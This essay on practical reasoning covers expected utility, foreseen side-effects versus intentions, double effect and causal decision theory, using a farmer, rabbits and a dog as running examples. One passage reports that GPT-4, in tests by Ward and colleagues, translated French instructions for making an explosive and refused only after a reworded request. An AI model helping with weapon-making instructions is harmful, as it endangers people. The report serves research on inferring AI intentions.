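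Dewey and Fehige disagree about what happens when someone thinks through the consequences of a plan and no longer wants to carry it out. For Dewey, deliberation changes what the person values. Fehige considers a case from the philosopher John McDowell, in which someone seems to want to tell the truth, realises that this would betray a friend's secret, and then no longer wants to tell it. McDowell says the discovery has "silenced" the desire rather than outweighed it. Fehige replies that the person never wanted to tell the truth in that way and has only now found this out. The two accounts recommend the same action. But silencing is a problem for anyone who weighs consequences by simple addition, because a clear field might be worth a great deal to the farmer if the dog is alive and nothing if it is dead.

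### The farmer's sums

Expected utility can cope with that difficulty, because it assigns a value to each complete outcome, such as "field clear, dog dead, brambles". If the field's value depends on the dog, the farmer can give that outcome whatever value seems right. When the values do not depend on one another, there is a shortcut. The farmer can take the consequences one at a time:

EU(action) = Σ P(consequence | action) × value(consequence) − cost(action)

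This gives the same answer as valuing whole outcomes, even if some consequences make others more likely, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a field with no rabbits 100, brambles −30 and a harmed dog −80. Using the poison is worth −5 in itself, and using the fence −20. The poison clears the field with probability 0.9 and harms the dog with probability 0.5. The fence clears the field with probability 0.8 and does not harm the dog. If the field is cleared, brambles are certain to grow.

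| What the farmer counts | Poison | Fence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and cost | 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 | 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 | 0 |
| Aim, cost and dog | 85 − 0.5 × 80 = 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Everything, brambles at −30 | 45 − 0.9 × 30 = 18 | 60 − 0.8 × 30 = 36 | 0 |
| Everything, brambles at −110 | 45 − 0.9 × 110 = −54 | 60 − 0.8 × 110 = −28 | 0 |

Poison wins easily if only the aim and the cost count. Counting the dog as well puts the fence ahead. Counting the brambles but not the dog would leave poison ahead by 58 to 36. The brambles narrow poison's lead slightly because poison is more likely to clear the field, and therefore more likely to result in brambles. An end-effect can thus affect the choice between means that differ in their likelihood of success, though here it is too small to change the result.

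In the last row, a field cleared of rabbits but full of brambles is worth 100 − 110 = −10. The side-effect only changed which method the farmer should use, but this end-effect means the farmer should give up the aim and keep the rabbits, because even a free and perfectly safe way of removing them would leave the farmer worse off.

In an intermediate case, the brambles are worth −85. A clear field is still worth 15 on balance, so the farmer would be pleased to hear that the rabbits had died out by themselves. But the fence scores 0.8 × 15 − 20 = −8, and poison scores even lower. The farmer is like von Wright's man on the way to the station, who would like to catch the train but won't run for it. Neither the cost of the fence nor the brambles alone would put the farmer off, but together they do, so von Wright was sensible to count both against the action.

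The probabilities in the table should reflect whether the agent will follow through, as well as facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which a journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, and he cannot do so without accepting, but if he accepts he will probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position except that he would write it. Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept than Dispatch does, even though accepting is a necessary step for both. Some philosophers disagree and say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review. If the agent's own habits count, a farmer who has left three fences half-finished should perhaps put the chance of success below 0.8.

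### Consequences that resist comparison

A farmer who is fond of the dog may object that it makes no sense to call its injury four-fifths as bad as a clear field is good, because no one could know that.

The number is less peculiar than it looks, because it summarises the farmer's preferences. On this scale, −80 means that the farmer is indifferent between leaving things as they are and a gamble with a 4 in 9 chance of a clear field and a 5 in 9 chance of a harmed dog. If that gamble horrifies the farmer, the number should be lower than −80. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this way of measuring utility standard in the 1940s. But the method works only if, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who says that the dog and the field cannot be compared denies this, so the method does not answer their objection. Von Wright assumed much the same when he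 allowed only three replies to his question: X+C, not-X+C′, or no preference.

People sometimes seem to give none of these replies. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test. Suppose the farmer has thought hard and prefers neither the poison nor the fence. If the two were equal in value, a small discount on the wire would make the fence better. If the discount makes no difference, the farmer was unable to rank the two, rather than indifferent. Many people choosing between careers would recognise this, since a small rise in one salary would not help them decide.

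Dewey replied in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), that such goods have no fixed ranking but acquire one when circumstances force a choice. A man may enjoy talking with friends, hearing a symphony and eating dinner, each for what it is. Asking which is worth most is pointless unless they compete. If he can have only one this evening, the answer depends on whether he is starving and how often he gets to hear music. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought the same of the weights that people bring to a decision. Suppose a man who normally buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. His old priorities do not settle which suit to buy. He may decide that style matters more than usual, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit once.

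So the farmer only has to weigh this dog against this field, and does not need a general rate of exchange between dogs and grass. That makes many comparisons easier, but it does not show that every comparison has an answer. Someone who has to choose will choose something even when there is no answer to find.

The farmer can often choose without an exact number. With everything else as in the third row, the fence beats poison as long as harm to the dog is worse than −44, a loss of a little less than half the value of the clear field. People who cannot put a figure on harm to their dog may still be quite sure that it is worse than that. A farmer who is unsure even of this can still reject a second brand of poison that costs more than the first and is no safer and no more effective, since that requires no comparison between dogs and fields.

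Weber allowed that an agent might choose between conflicting ends out of commitment to a value, without ranking them on a scale. He thought such an agent is instrumentally rational only in choosing the means. Incomparability therefore limits how often weighing can settle a choice. It does not justify ignoring the danger to the dog, which remains a reason against the poison even if the farmer cannot say whether that reason is sufficient.

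### How much the farmer has to know

The table required three values, three probabilities and two costs, and the farmer may have a firm opinion about only half of them. Larger decisions are harder to assess. Von Wright mentions people who have to choose between marrying and staying single, or between a post abroad and life at home. They can be certain that the choice will change their lives but have no idea whether it will be for the better. He thought that forming a judgement is sometimes so difficult that it is useless even to try.

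Part of the reply is that the view concerns only *foreseen* consequences, so a farmer who has no idea that brambles will come can leave them out and still weigh everything the view requires. Perhaps the farmer should have asked someone, but asking has a drawback too, since it takes time.

Uncertainty about a consequence is also a poor reason for ignoring it. Leaving the dog out of the sum has the same effect as setting the chance of harm at zero, which the farmer knows is wrong. A rough estimate is often enough. With the values in the third row, the fence is better whenever the chance of harm is above 0.275, so a farmer who thinks it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 can choose the fence without a more precise estimate. If the estimate ran from 0.1 to 0.5, the farmer would need to ask the vet about the chance of harm before deciding. The same calculation shows when a precaution would be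 worth taking. If shutting the dog in the yard for a month reduced the chance of harm to 0.1 but took 5 off the score, poison would score 58 − 8 − 5 = 45, which is more than the fence.

The narrow view also involves guesswork. Under it, the farmer still has to compare the 0.9 with the 0.8, and lays poison based on those figures while disregarding the 0.5, which may be no less reliable.

### What is left for the aim to do

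In the formula, "field clear" is one term among others. Someone who saw only the table could guess from the 100 that clearing the field was the aim, but it might equally be a by-product of something else. If choosing only means finding the highest total, it can seem that agents rank outcomes but have no aims. That would be strange, since people plainly do some things for the sake of others and organise years of their lives around their aims.

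Dewey was impatient with the idea of a single all-important end, but he had a good account of what aims are for. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he described an aim as a foreseen consequence that ends deliberation and sets off the act. It need not be the most important consequence. A man's work may keep his family alive even if he doesn't think about that while working, and someone with a mosquito in the room may think only of getting rid of it, although other effects of what he does matter far more. On this account, an aim serves to direct what one is doing now, as the stars help a sailor steer although he isn't sailing to them. Even the harbour is mainly the point at which the sailor will have to start doing something else.

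Such a device can work without any extra points in the comparison. The farmer thinks of poison and fences, out of the thousands of things a person could do on a Saturday, because the farmer wants the field clear. Without some aim, the farmer would have no options to put in the table's columns. After the choice, the farmer uses the aim to decide what to check and when to stop, since the job is finished when the rabbits are gone.

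An agent that is always ready to weigh everything again can still persevere, because work already done no longer counts against a project. This answers another form of the objection, that such an agent seems likely to abandon each project for the next. When the farmer has done half the work on the fence, the remaining work subtracts only 10, so finishing scores 0.8 × 70 − 10 = 46, compared with 36 at the outset, while poison still scores 18. Barring bad news, the case for finishing gets stronger with every post, although the clear field is worth no more than before.

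## Weighing a side-effect without aiming at it

Suppose the farmer cannot get wire for a fence and has nowhere to shut the dog in. Poison scores 18 once the farmer counts the dog and the brambles, and doing nothing scores 0. The farmer lays the poison, knowing that the dog has an even chance of being harmed. On the third view, this danger is part of what the farmer decides on but not part of what the farmer intends. Philosophers have found it hard to explain how someone can decide on a whole course of action and intend only part of it, even though the idea sounds like common sense.

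### Three claims that conflict

Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the difficulty as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- *Rational Side Effects*: a fully rational agent can foresee an important side-effect of an action without intending it.
- *Holistic Decisions*: if a fully rational agent considers an important side-effect while deliberating and then decides on the action, the agent also decides to bring about the side-effect.
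- *Decision-to-Intention*: an agent intends whatever it decides to do.

The farmer considered the danger to the dog and decided to use poison. Holistic Decisions implies that the farmer decided to endanger the dog, and Decision-to-Intention then implies that the farmer intends to endanger it. But according to Rational Side Effects, the farmer could be perfectly rational without intending to endanger the dog.

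Rozeboom would give up Rational Side Effects only as a last resort. Philosophers have long argued about whether intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it, and both sides assume that a rational person can foresee a harm without intending it. A more practical reason to keep the claim is that intending something commits an agent to much more than expecting it does.

### What an intention does that a forecast does not

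The American philosopher Michael Bratman compared two bomber pilots in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots are certain that the children will die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the "commonsense psychology" of such cases, not their morality.

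In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2022) lists three features of intention that Bratman emphasised. An intention gives the agent the problem of finding a means, rules out options incompatible with it, and normally leads the agent to try. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. If a proposed troop movement would make the enemy evacuate the children, he has to oppose the movement or change his plan, whereas Strategic Bomber can welcome it. If the children survive, only Terror Bomber has a reason to go back.

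The farmer resembles Strategic Bomber. The farmer intends to clear the field, and so buys bait, finds the burrows, and turns away a neighbour who wants to breed rabbits there. If half the rabbits survive, the farmer lays more bait. The farmer does nothing comparable to make sure the dog is harmed. If a friend offers to look after the dog for a month, the farmer can gladly accept without changing the rest of the plan.

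Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a planning architecture that Bratman designed with David Israel and Martha Pollack. To save computation, the architecture by default discards any option that conflicts with the agent's existing intentions, although a separate mechanism can restore an option worth reconsidering. If such a machine stored "the dog comes to harm" as an intention, it would by default discard the friend's offer, so recording a side-effect as an intention would make the machine worse at avoiding it.

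An intention supports predictions about the agent's own behaviour, but White argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* that it cannot justify taking the means merely by making the end more likely. In White's example, someone can spend the afternoon either with a friend who lives north of the river or at a museum to the south. Crossing the river is pointless unless the person will go on to visit the friend, and intending to visit gives some assurance of that. If this assurance were what justified the crossing, someone who chose the worse of two ends would have more reason to take steps towards it than towards the better one, simply because they had chosen it. White proposes instead that an end worth pursuing gives us reason to take the means *for the sake of* that end. The farmer may predict both an empty field and a sick dog, but buys the bait for the sake of the empty field.

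Computer scientists ran into a version of the problem when they tried to represent goals in logic. *Pro-attitudes* describes the obvious method, which gives the agent a set of possible worlds in which it gets what it wants. The agent has φ as a goal if φ is true in every world in the set. In the earlier dentist example, every world in which the patient gets a filling also contains pain, so the logic makes pain one of the patient's goals. Hare's rule led from drunkenness to the hangover in the same way. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in lecture slides on practical reasoning, call this the "side effect or package deal problem". They require that an agent be able to intend φ and believe that φ implies ψ without intending ψ.

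Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, met this requirement by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Roughly, an intention involves a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that it never will, or that its reason for having the goal no longer holds. The patient's pain is not a persistent goal. If the dentist offers a numbing injection, the patient still wants the filling but stops expecting pain and drops it from the plan, even though the pain was neither achieved nor impossible. This solution depends on the patient being able to stop believing that fillings hurt, so it is less convincing for a consequence that the agent could never imagine avoiding.

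### Leaving the side-effect out of the decision

If we keep Rational Side Effects, we have to give up one of the other two claims. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave up Holistic Decisions in *Change in View* (1986). In the simplest case, a person decides on an end and a set of means. Harman thought all decisions should stay as close to this as possible, because people can keep only so much in mind. The farmer already believes the dog may come to harm, and can draw on that belief if the dog goes missing. Including the danger in the decision would use up attention for no benefit.

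In a 1995 article, Stewart Goetz also rejected the claim. He held that a decision includes only the features of an action that the agent regards as reasons for it, since only they can explain why the agent chose it. Asked why he laid the poison, the farmer would mention the rabbits, not the danger to the dog. On Goetz's view, a decision can still include a welcome side-effect, such as a fence keeping out a neighbour's sheep.

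Sarah Paul objects that once an agent has taken a side-effect into account in deliberation, we have no principled reason to place it among the agent's predictions rather than in the practical conclusion. The farmer reached both "I will clear the field" and "I will endanger the dog" by thinking about a single action. Rozeboom points out that Goetz can answer this by separating the considerations in favour of the poison from those against it. The objection is harder for Harman to answer, because he relies only on saving effort.

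Paul's larger target in *Deviant Formal Causation* was a theory inspired by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which holds that an action is intentional because the agent knows what they are doing without having to observe or infer it. Paul objected that people often know about the side-effects of their actions in the same way, so such knowledge cannot distinguish an aim from a side-effect. Van Miltenburg replied in *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects* that a better-developed account of this knowledge can distinguish the two.

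Rozeboom's objection to Harman and Goetz concerns what a decision is supposed to achieve. A father realises he cannot both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview, but because the choice makes him uncomfortable, he treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than decides. Although he remembers the child and understands the situation, he has not settled the question he was deliberating about, which included whether to leave the child there.

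On Rozeboom's account, people remain undecided because they are not yet willing to accept the drawbacks of any of their options. A decision has to make them willing, and believing that an option has a drawback is not enough to do that. Suppose the farmer decides on poison and then learns from the vet that this bait attracts dogs. The farmer now believes that the plan has a further drawback, and may therefore start deliberating again. If believing in a drawback were enough for accepting it, the vet's news would give the farmer no reason to reconsider. Conclusions about facts do not require this kind of willingness. For example, someone can conclude that it will rain without first becoming willing to put up with the evidence against rain.

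Harman could agree that a rational agent must be willing to bear the costs, but say that this willingness is neither a belief nor part of the decision. Rozeboom describes deciding to bear a cost as becoming willing to bear it, which need not commit the agent to bringing it about. So the disagreement is partly about how much the word "decision" covers. The father's case still counts against Harman's advice, because a person who follows that advice may know all the costs of a plan without having faced them.

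### Choosing the whole and intending a part

Bratman kept Holistic Decisions and rejected Decision-to-Intention. In his account, the agent builds up a scenario for each option. A scenario may begin as an action with a purpose and grow as the agent notices further means and consequences. The agent then chooses one scenario as a whole. Bratman thought that this takes only "clear-headedness and intellectual honesty", and he contrasted it with a strategy he called "Divide and Ignore", in which the agent notices each drawback and sets it aside without ever considering the drawbacks together.

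The farmer's figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose harm to the dog is worth −120 instead of −80. Poison scores 85 if only the aim and the cost count. Subtracting only the 60 for the risk to the dog leaves 25, and subtracting only the 27 for the brambles leaves 58, so neither drawback seems serious enough to rule out the poison. Subtracting both leaves −2, so the farmer should put up with the rabbits.

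Bratman thought that an agent who chooses a scenario will often intend all of it, but that the agent's personal policies can rule out intending some parts. For example, the farmer can choose the scenario in which the dog may come to harm, but a policy of never hurting an animal in one's care prevents the farmer from intending that harm.

Rozeboom replies that an agent can avoid Divide and Ignore just by having an accurate belief about the whole scenario, so the danger of that strategy does not show that the decision must include everything. The appeal to policies also explains too little. Few farmers have a policy about brambles, but a farmer who clears a field does not normally intend brambles to grow there. Peet adds that policies allow exceptions. Someone with a policy against killing who knowingly chooses to kill may have made an exception or acted inconsistently, and it is not clear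 that leaving the killing out of the intention would remove any inconsistency.

Rozeboom's own solution begins before the decision. Suppose a woman is considering whether to ask her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. Her request would also distract the supervisor from a colleague's poor work. She may foresee this and even want it, but it is not the purpose she has in mind for the request. To deliberate about an action, Rozeboom argues, she has to give it a purpose, and this involves a *qualified intention*:

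to do A in order to achieve E, provided that I decide to do A.

This intention already constrains her. If she must ask in person by five o'clock and the journey takes two hours, at three she has to set off or stop deliberating.

Once she decides to ask, the condition holds, and she simply intends to ask in order to watch the parade. Her decision includes the same action and purpose, but unlike the intention, it also includes the side-effects, because it has to settle her mind about the important costs and benefits. Here Rozeboom uses Harman's point about saving effort. If the woman's qualified intention included the distraction, she would also have to keep track of the means to it, which she has no need to do.

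Peet doubts that Rozeboom can separate decisions from intentions so sharply, since an intention seems to be the state of having settled a question about what to do. He proposes that some intentions are comparative. In his example, Ben is pumping poisonous gas into a house for three million dollars when he discovers that a family is inside, and he reluctantly continues. According to Peet, Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*. He would not try to stop them from escaping. Similarly, the farmer intends to endanger the dog rather than keep the rabbits, but he does not intend to endanger it rather than keep it safe.

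This lets Peet preserve versions of both Holistic Decisions and Decision-to-Intention. But a merely comparative intention need not make the agent look for a means to the side-effect or reject options that would prevent it, so someone might doubt that it is an intention. Peet thinks this is largely a question of terminology. He also points out that Ben does have a practical problem, because he must overcome his scruples to keep pumping. Strategic Bomber might have to steel himself too. A side-effect can therefore affect how someone carries out a plan even if they do nothing to bring it about for its own sake.

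### Testing what an agent intends

These theories describe states of mind, which are hard to observe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a test that uses only the agent's beliefs and preferences. Imagine that an outcome was going to happen anyway, just as it would if the agent acted. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent was acting to affect that outcome. In simplified form, someone who does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if, for some alternative *b*:

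EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O fixed as it would be under a)

Another condition excludes irrelevant outcomes by requiring that no smaller set of fixed outcomes would have been enough. In the earlier example, Bob's garage fire brought him the insurance money and destroyed Alice's car. Suppose he values the money at 100, the loss of the garage at −30, and the loss of Alice's car at −20.

| What would happen anyway | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
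|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 | 0 |
| Alice loses her car | 50 | −20 |
| Bob gets the money | 50 | 100 |
| Both outcomes | 50 | 100 − 20 = 80 |

Bob does not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still burn the garage if she were going to lose the car anyway. He does intend to get the money, since he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He would also leave it alone if both outcomes were certain, but this does not make the loss of the car part of his intention, because making the money certain is enough to change his choice. If he disliked Alice and valued the loss of her car at +20, the loss would be welcome but still a side-effect. Burning the garage would then score 90, and he would still prefer to leave it alone if the money were certain.

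In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The test therefore has to fix both deaths together, and it counts both as intended.

For the farmer who can only lay poison or do nothing, the test gives the result that the third view requires. If the field were going to be cleared anyway with the same probability, doing nothing would score 0.9 × (100 − 30) = 63, which beats poison at 18. If instead the danger to the dog were going to exist anyway, doing nothing would score −40, and if the brambles were, −27. Both scores are below 18, so the farmer would still lay the poison in either case. By this test, then, neither the side-effect nor the end-effect is intended.

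Which effects count as intended depends partly on which alternatives we compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both effects. Compared with another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. This is not a problem if we say which alternative we mean, but the question "what did he intend?" is incomplete without one.

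What an agent intends also depends on how we describe the outcomes, as a version of the trolley problem shows. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. If the model represents the collision and the death separately, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If the model uses a single variable for both, the agent intends the death as well, even though its action and the results are the same.

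Ward and colleagues found another fault in the 2018 definition. Once the definition has identified which variables an agent wants to affect, it counts the best value that the agent considers possible as the intended one. Suppose a program recommends videos to keep a user watching, and the best result for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot affect whether the user falls asleep. Yet under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to watch only if the user falls asleep, and not when its recommendations keep the user watching. Ward and colleagues' definition holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances in which the agent wanted to cause it. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision causes.

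They also show that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the outcome, to something the agent values. If Bob did not care about Alice's car at all, no arrow would lead from the car to anything he values, so we could conclude that he did not intend to destroy it. But he regrets its loss, so there is such an arrow, and we need the numbers to show that he did not burn the garage in order to destroy the car.

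An observer often knows neither an agent's values nor its beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore suggest making the outcome certain and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. They tried this with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged the user to call for emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get help to the user.

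In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence, which named the explosive, changed how the model classified the request or which of its goals prevailed. Similarly, news that the dog was already ill might upset the farmer so much that he abandoned the poison, although he had never wanted the dog to suffer.

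### Whether an unintended harm should weigh less

Bratman and Rozeboom explain how a person can leave a harm out of an intention, but that is no reason for the farmer to give the dog less weight. The risk subtracts 40 from the score whether the farmer intends the harm or only foresees it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define blameworthiness separately from intention. Their measure compares an action with each alternative:

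blameworthiness = increase in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

*N* is chosen to reflect how far cost should excuse someone, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest found when the action is compared with each alternative. The poison raises the probability of harm to the dog by 0.5 compared with doing nothing, and doing nothing would take no extra effort, so the farmer is blameworthy to degree 0.5. Whether the farmer intended the harm doesn't affect this degree.

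The doctrine of double effect makes a moral claim about intention. It holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side-effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may defend themselves with force that kills an attacker, provided that they aim to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions:

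- The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The doctrine does not excuse every harm that an agent regrets. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor wants only to relieve the pain. Many defenders also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives, and Michael Walzer argued that agents should accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. The doctrine is usually applied to killing people, but if we extend it to the dog, it does not justify the poison when the farmer could easily build a fence.

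In the standard illustration with the two pilots, Terror Bomber uses the children's deaths as a means and Strategic Bomber does not, so defenders of the doctrine conclude that only Strategic Bomber may be acting permissibly. But the looped track shows that it can be hard to say which harms are part of the means. Terror Bomber could raise what philosophers call the problem of closeness by arguing that he needs the children only to appear dead until the war is over, and that their actual deaths are a side-effect.

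Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine to deal with it. His version focuses on whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something to further a purpose. Terror Bomber does this even if he intends only that the children appear dead. So does the person who diverts the trolley onto the loop. Quinn's justification is broadly Kantian. Such an agent does harm and also presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes, whereas Strategic Bomber has no use for the children. Quinn thought that using people in this way can be justified, but that it requires a greater benefit than causing the same harm as a side-effect. Side-effects still matter on this version of the doctrine.

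This revision also covers some actions that defenders of the doctrine want to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to protect his comrades. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else pushed the soldier onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that something other than the difference between means and side-effects must explain why the soldier may sacrifice himself. Quinn's Kantian justification suggests an explanation, since the soldier does not treat anyone else as available for his purposes. But that explanation depends on consent, which is not among Mangan's conditions. Those conditions also omit the duty in international humanitarian law to warn civilians before an attack when circumstances permit.

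Moral judgement may also influence what people count as intended. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track worker. Many people would be inclined to say this person intended the worker's death, although they would not say so of someone who did the same to save five people. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. The formal test does not have this bias. If the worker were going to die anyway, the flower lover would still divert the trolley, so the death is unintended. Diverting it is wrong because a flower is not worth a life, and we can see that without the doctrine.

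The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that the doctrine directs an agent's attention to the wrong thing. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be bizarre to reply that it depends on what his intentions would be. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, which he cannot learn about by examining his own mind.

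A defender could answer that the pilot is asking which plan to adopt. Destroying the factory and killing the children are different plans, since they require different actions if the children leave town. This is a good reply when the plans might lead to different actions. It is less persuasive if two pilots drop identical bombs on the same factory, one to destroy it and the other to kill the children, because the children's parents would seem to have the same complaint against both.

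T. M. Scanlon holds in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that the second pilot may be doing something permissible for a terrible reason. The pilot's intention does not make the bombing wrong if the factory was sufficient reason for it, but it shows what is wrong with how he decided. Scanlon also accepts that intentions can matter as evidence about what someone will do. If the children survive, the second pilot may well come back to kill them, so his commander has good reason not to send him.

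## How causal beliefs decide what counts as a consequence

An agent considers a harm, whether intended or only foreseen, because the agent believes that some action may cause it. The farmer worries about the dog because he thinks that dogs eat bait and that the bait would make this one ill. If he thought the bait was harmless to dogs, the dog would give him no reason to avoid using it. He would have an extra reason against the fence if he thought that fences made ewes miscarry. Two agents who want the same things can therefore choose differently without either reasoning badly.

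### How value passes back from outcomes to actions

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes an artificial agent whose goal is a loud noise. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, in a room with an uncovered window. During a thunderstorm it records that a loud sound often follows a sudden rise in brightness within thirty seconds, and that the brighter the flash, the sooner and louder the sound. It has also found that lighting up the monitor brightens the camera's picture. It hypothesizes that flashes cause noise, and considers flashing the monitor.

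The noise is worth 100 to the system. It is 80% confident in the hypothesis, and expects that if the hypothesis is true, a noise will follow a flash 95% of the time. A flash is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, or 75 after subtracting a penalty of 1. Brightness has value only because the system believes it leads to noise, and flashing the monitor has value because it leads to brightness.

Only the difference that the action makes should count. A real bolt of lightning might produce a noise even if the system did nothing. Yudkowsky puts the chance of that at about 1%, which reduces the advantage of flashing to about 74. In general:

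value passed back to an action = value(outcome) × [P(outcome if the agent acts) − P(outcome if it does not)]

The same formula applies to harms. Suppose a neighbour has already put bait along the boundary, so that the farmer's dog has a 0.4 chance of being harmed even if the farmer lays no poison, and a 0.5 chance if he does. The danger to the dog then subtracts only 0.1 × 80 = 8 from the score for poison, instead of 40. If disease were about to kill the rabbits anyway, the brambles would not count against the poison, but the farmer would also have no reason to lay it.

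The system flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the hypothesis is true in 80, with a noise in 76 and silence in 4. It is false in the other 20, which are all silent. Silence leaves 24 cases, and the hypothesis is true in 4 of them, so the system's confidence falls to about 17%. A second flash still has an expected net value of about 15, so the system tries again. When that fails too, its confidence falls to about 1%. Another flash would have a slightly negative expected net value, so the system stops.

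Yudkowsky argues that the system can give up without anything like frustration. It also gives up more slowly on a hypothesis that makes a weaker prediction. If the system had expected a noise after only half of its flashes, the first silence would have reduced its confidence to 67%.

He contrasts this with a system in which value spreads by association. Such a system would come to value flashes because they had accompanied noise, and would keep flashing the monitor even when there was no noise. Flashes and thunder occur together only because lightning causes both.

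### Bad consequences and bad signs

A similar pattern can make a harmless action look dangerous. In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers still use the companies' story as a thought experiment.

Suppose Susan is certain that the story is true. Smoking is worth 10 to her and the disease −100, ten times the figures in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Her probability of disease is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. She thinks she is equally likely to do either, so her overall probability of disease is 0.5.

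*Evidential decision theory* uses the ordinary formula for expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. *Causal decision theory* instead uses how likely each outcome would be if the agent were to perform it:

EU(causal) = Σ P(outcome if the action were performed) × U(outcome)

The textbook illustrates the difference with an example in which we suppose that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we know, including that Hitler never used such weapons, we infer that something must have stopped him. If we ask instead what would have happened had Germany acquired them, the likely answer is that he would have used them.

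| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |
| Causal | 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

Susan will abstain if she follows evidential decision theory and smoke if she follows causal decision theory. Smoking comes out ahead by 10 in the causal calculation even if her overall probability of disease is not 0.5, because the same probability appears in both sums. Smoking would be bad news because it would suggest that she has the gene. But it would not make her more likely to fall ill, so the disease is not a side-effect of smoking in this story.

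Statisticians call this pattern confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents it with arrows from the gene to smoking and to the disease. To work out what smoking would do, we remove the arrow into smoking and set smoking to "yes", which leaves Susan's chance of having the gene unchanged. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, point out that real events sometimes remove such an arrow. The American draft lottery put men into the army regardless of their social background, so an economist could use it to estimate the effect of military service itself.

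Susan may not be certain what smoking causes. David Lewis proposed dividing the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. The agent then averages an action's value across the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. The noise-seeking system in effect did this with two hypotheses, one on which flashes caused noise and one on which they did not. If Susan thinks that smoking might raise her chance of disease from 0.2 to 0.8, she must weigh a possible loss of 60 against a certain gain of 10. She should give up smoking if she thinks the probability that smoking has this effect is above one in six.

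### Whether signs should count after all

Causal decision theorists can ask Susan to imagine a friend who has seen the result of her gene test. Susan will be better off by 10 if she smokes, whether or not she has the gene. The friend would therefore recommend smoking whatever the result, so Susan does not need to hear it. If she abstained, she would give up the pleasure of smoking only to avoid evidence that she has the gene.

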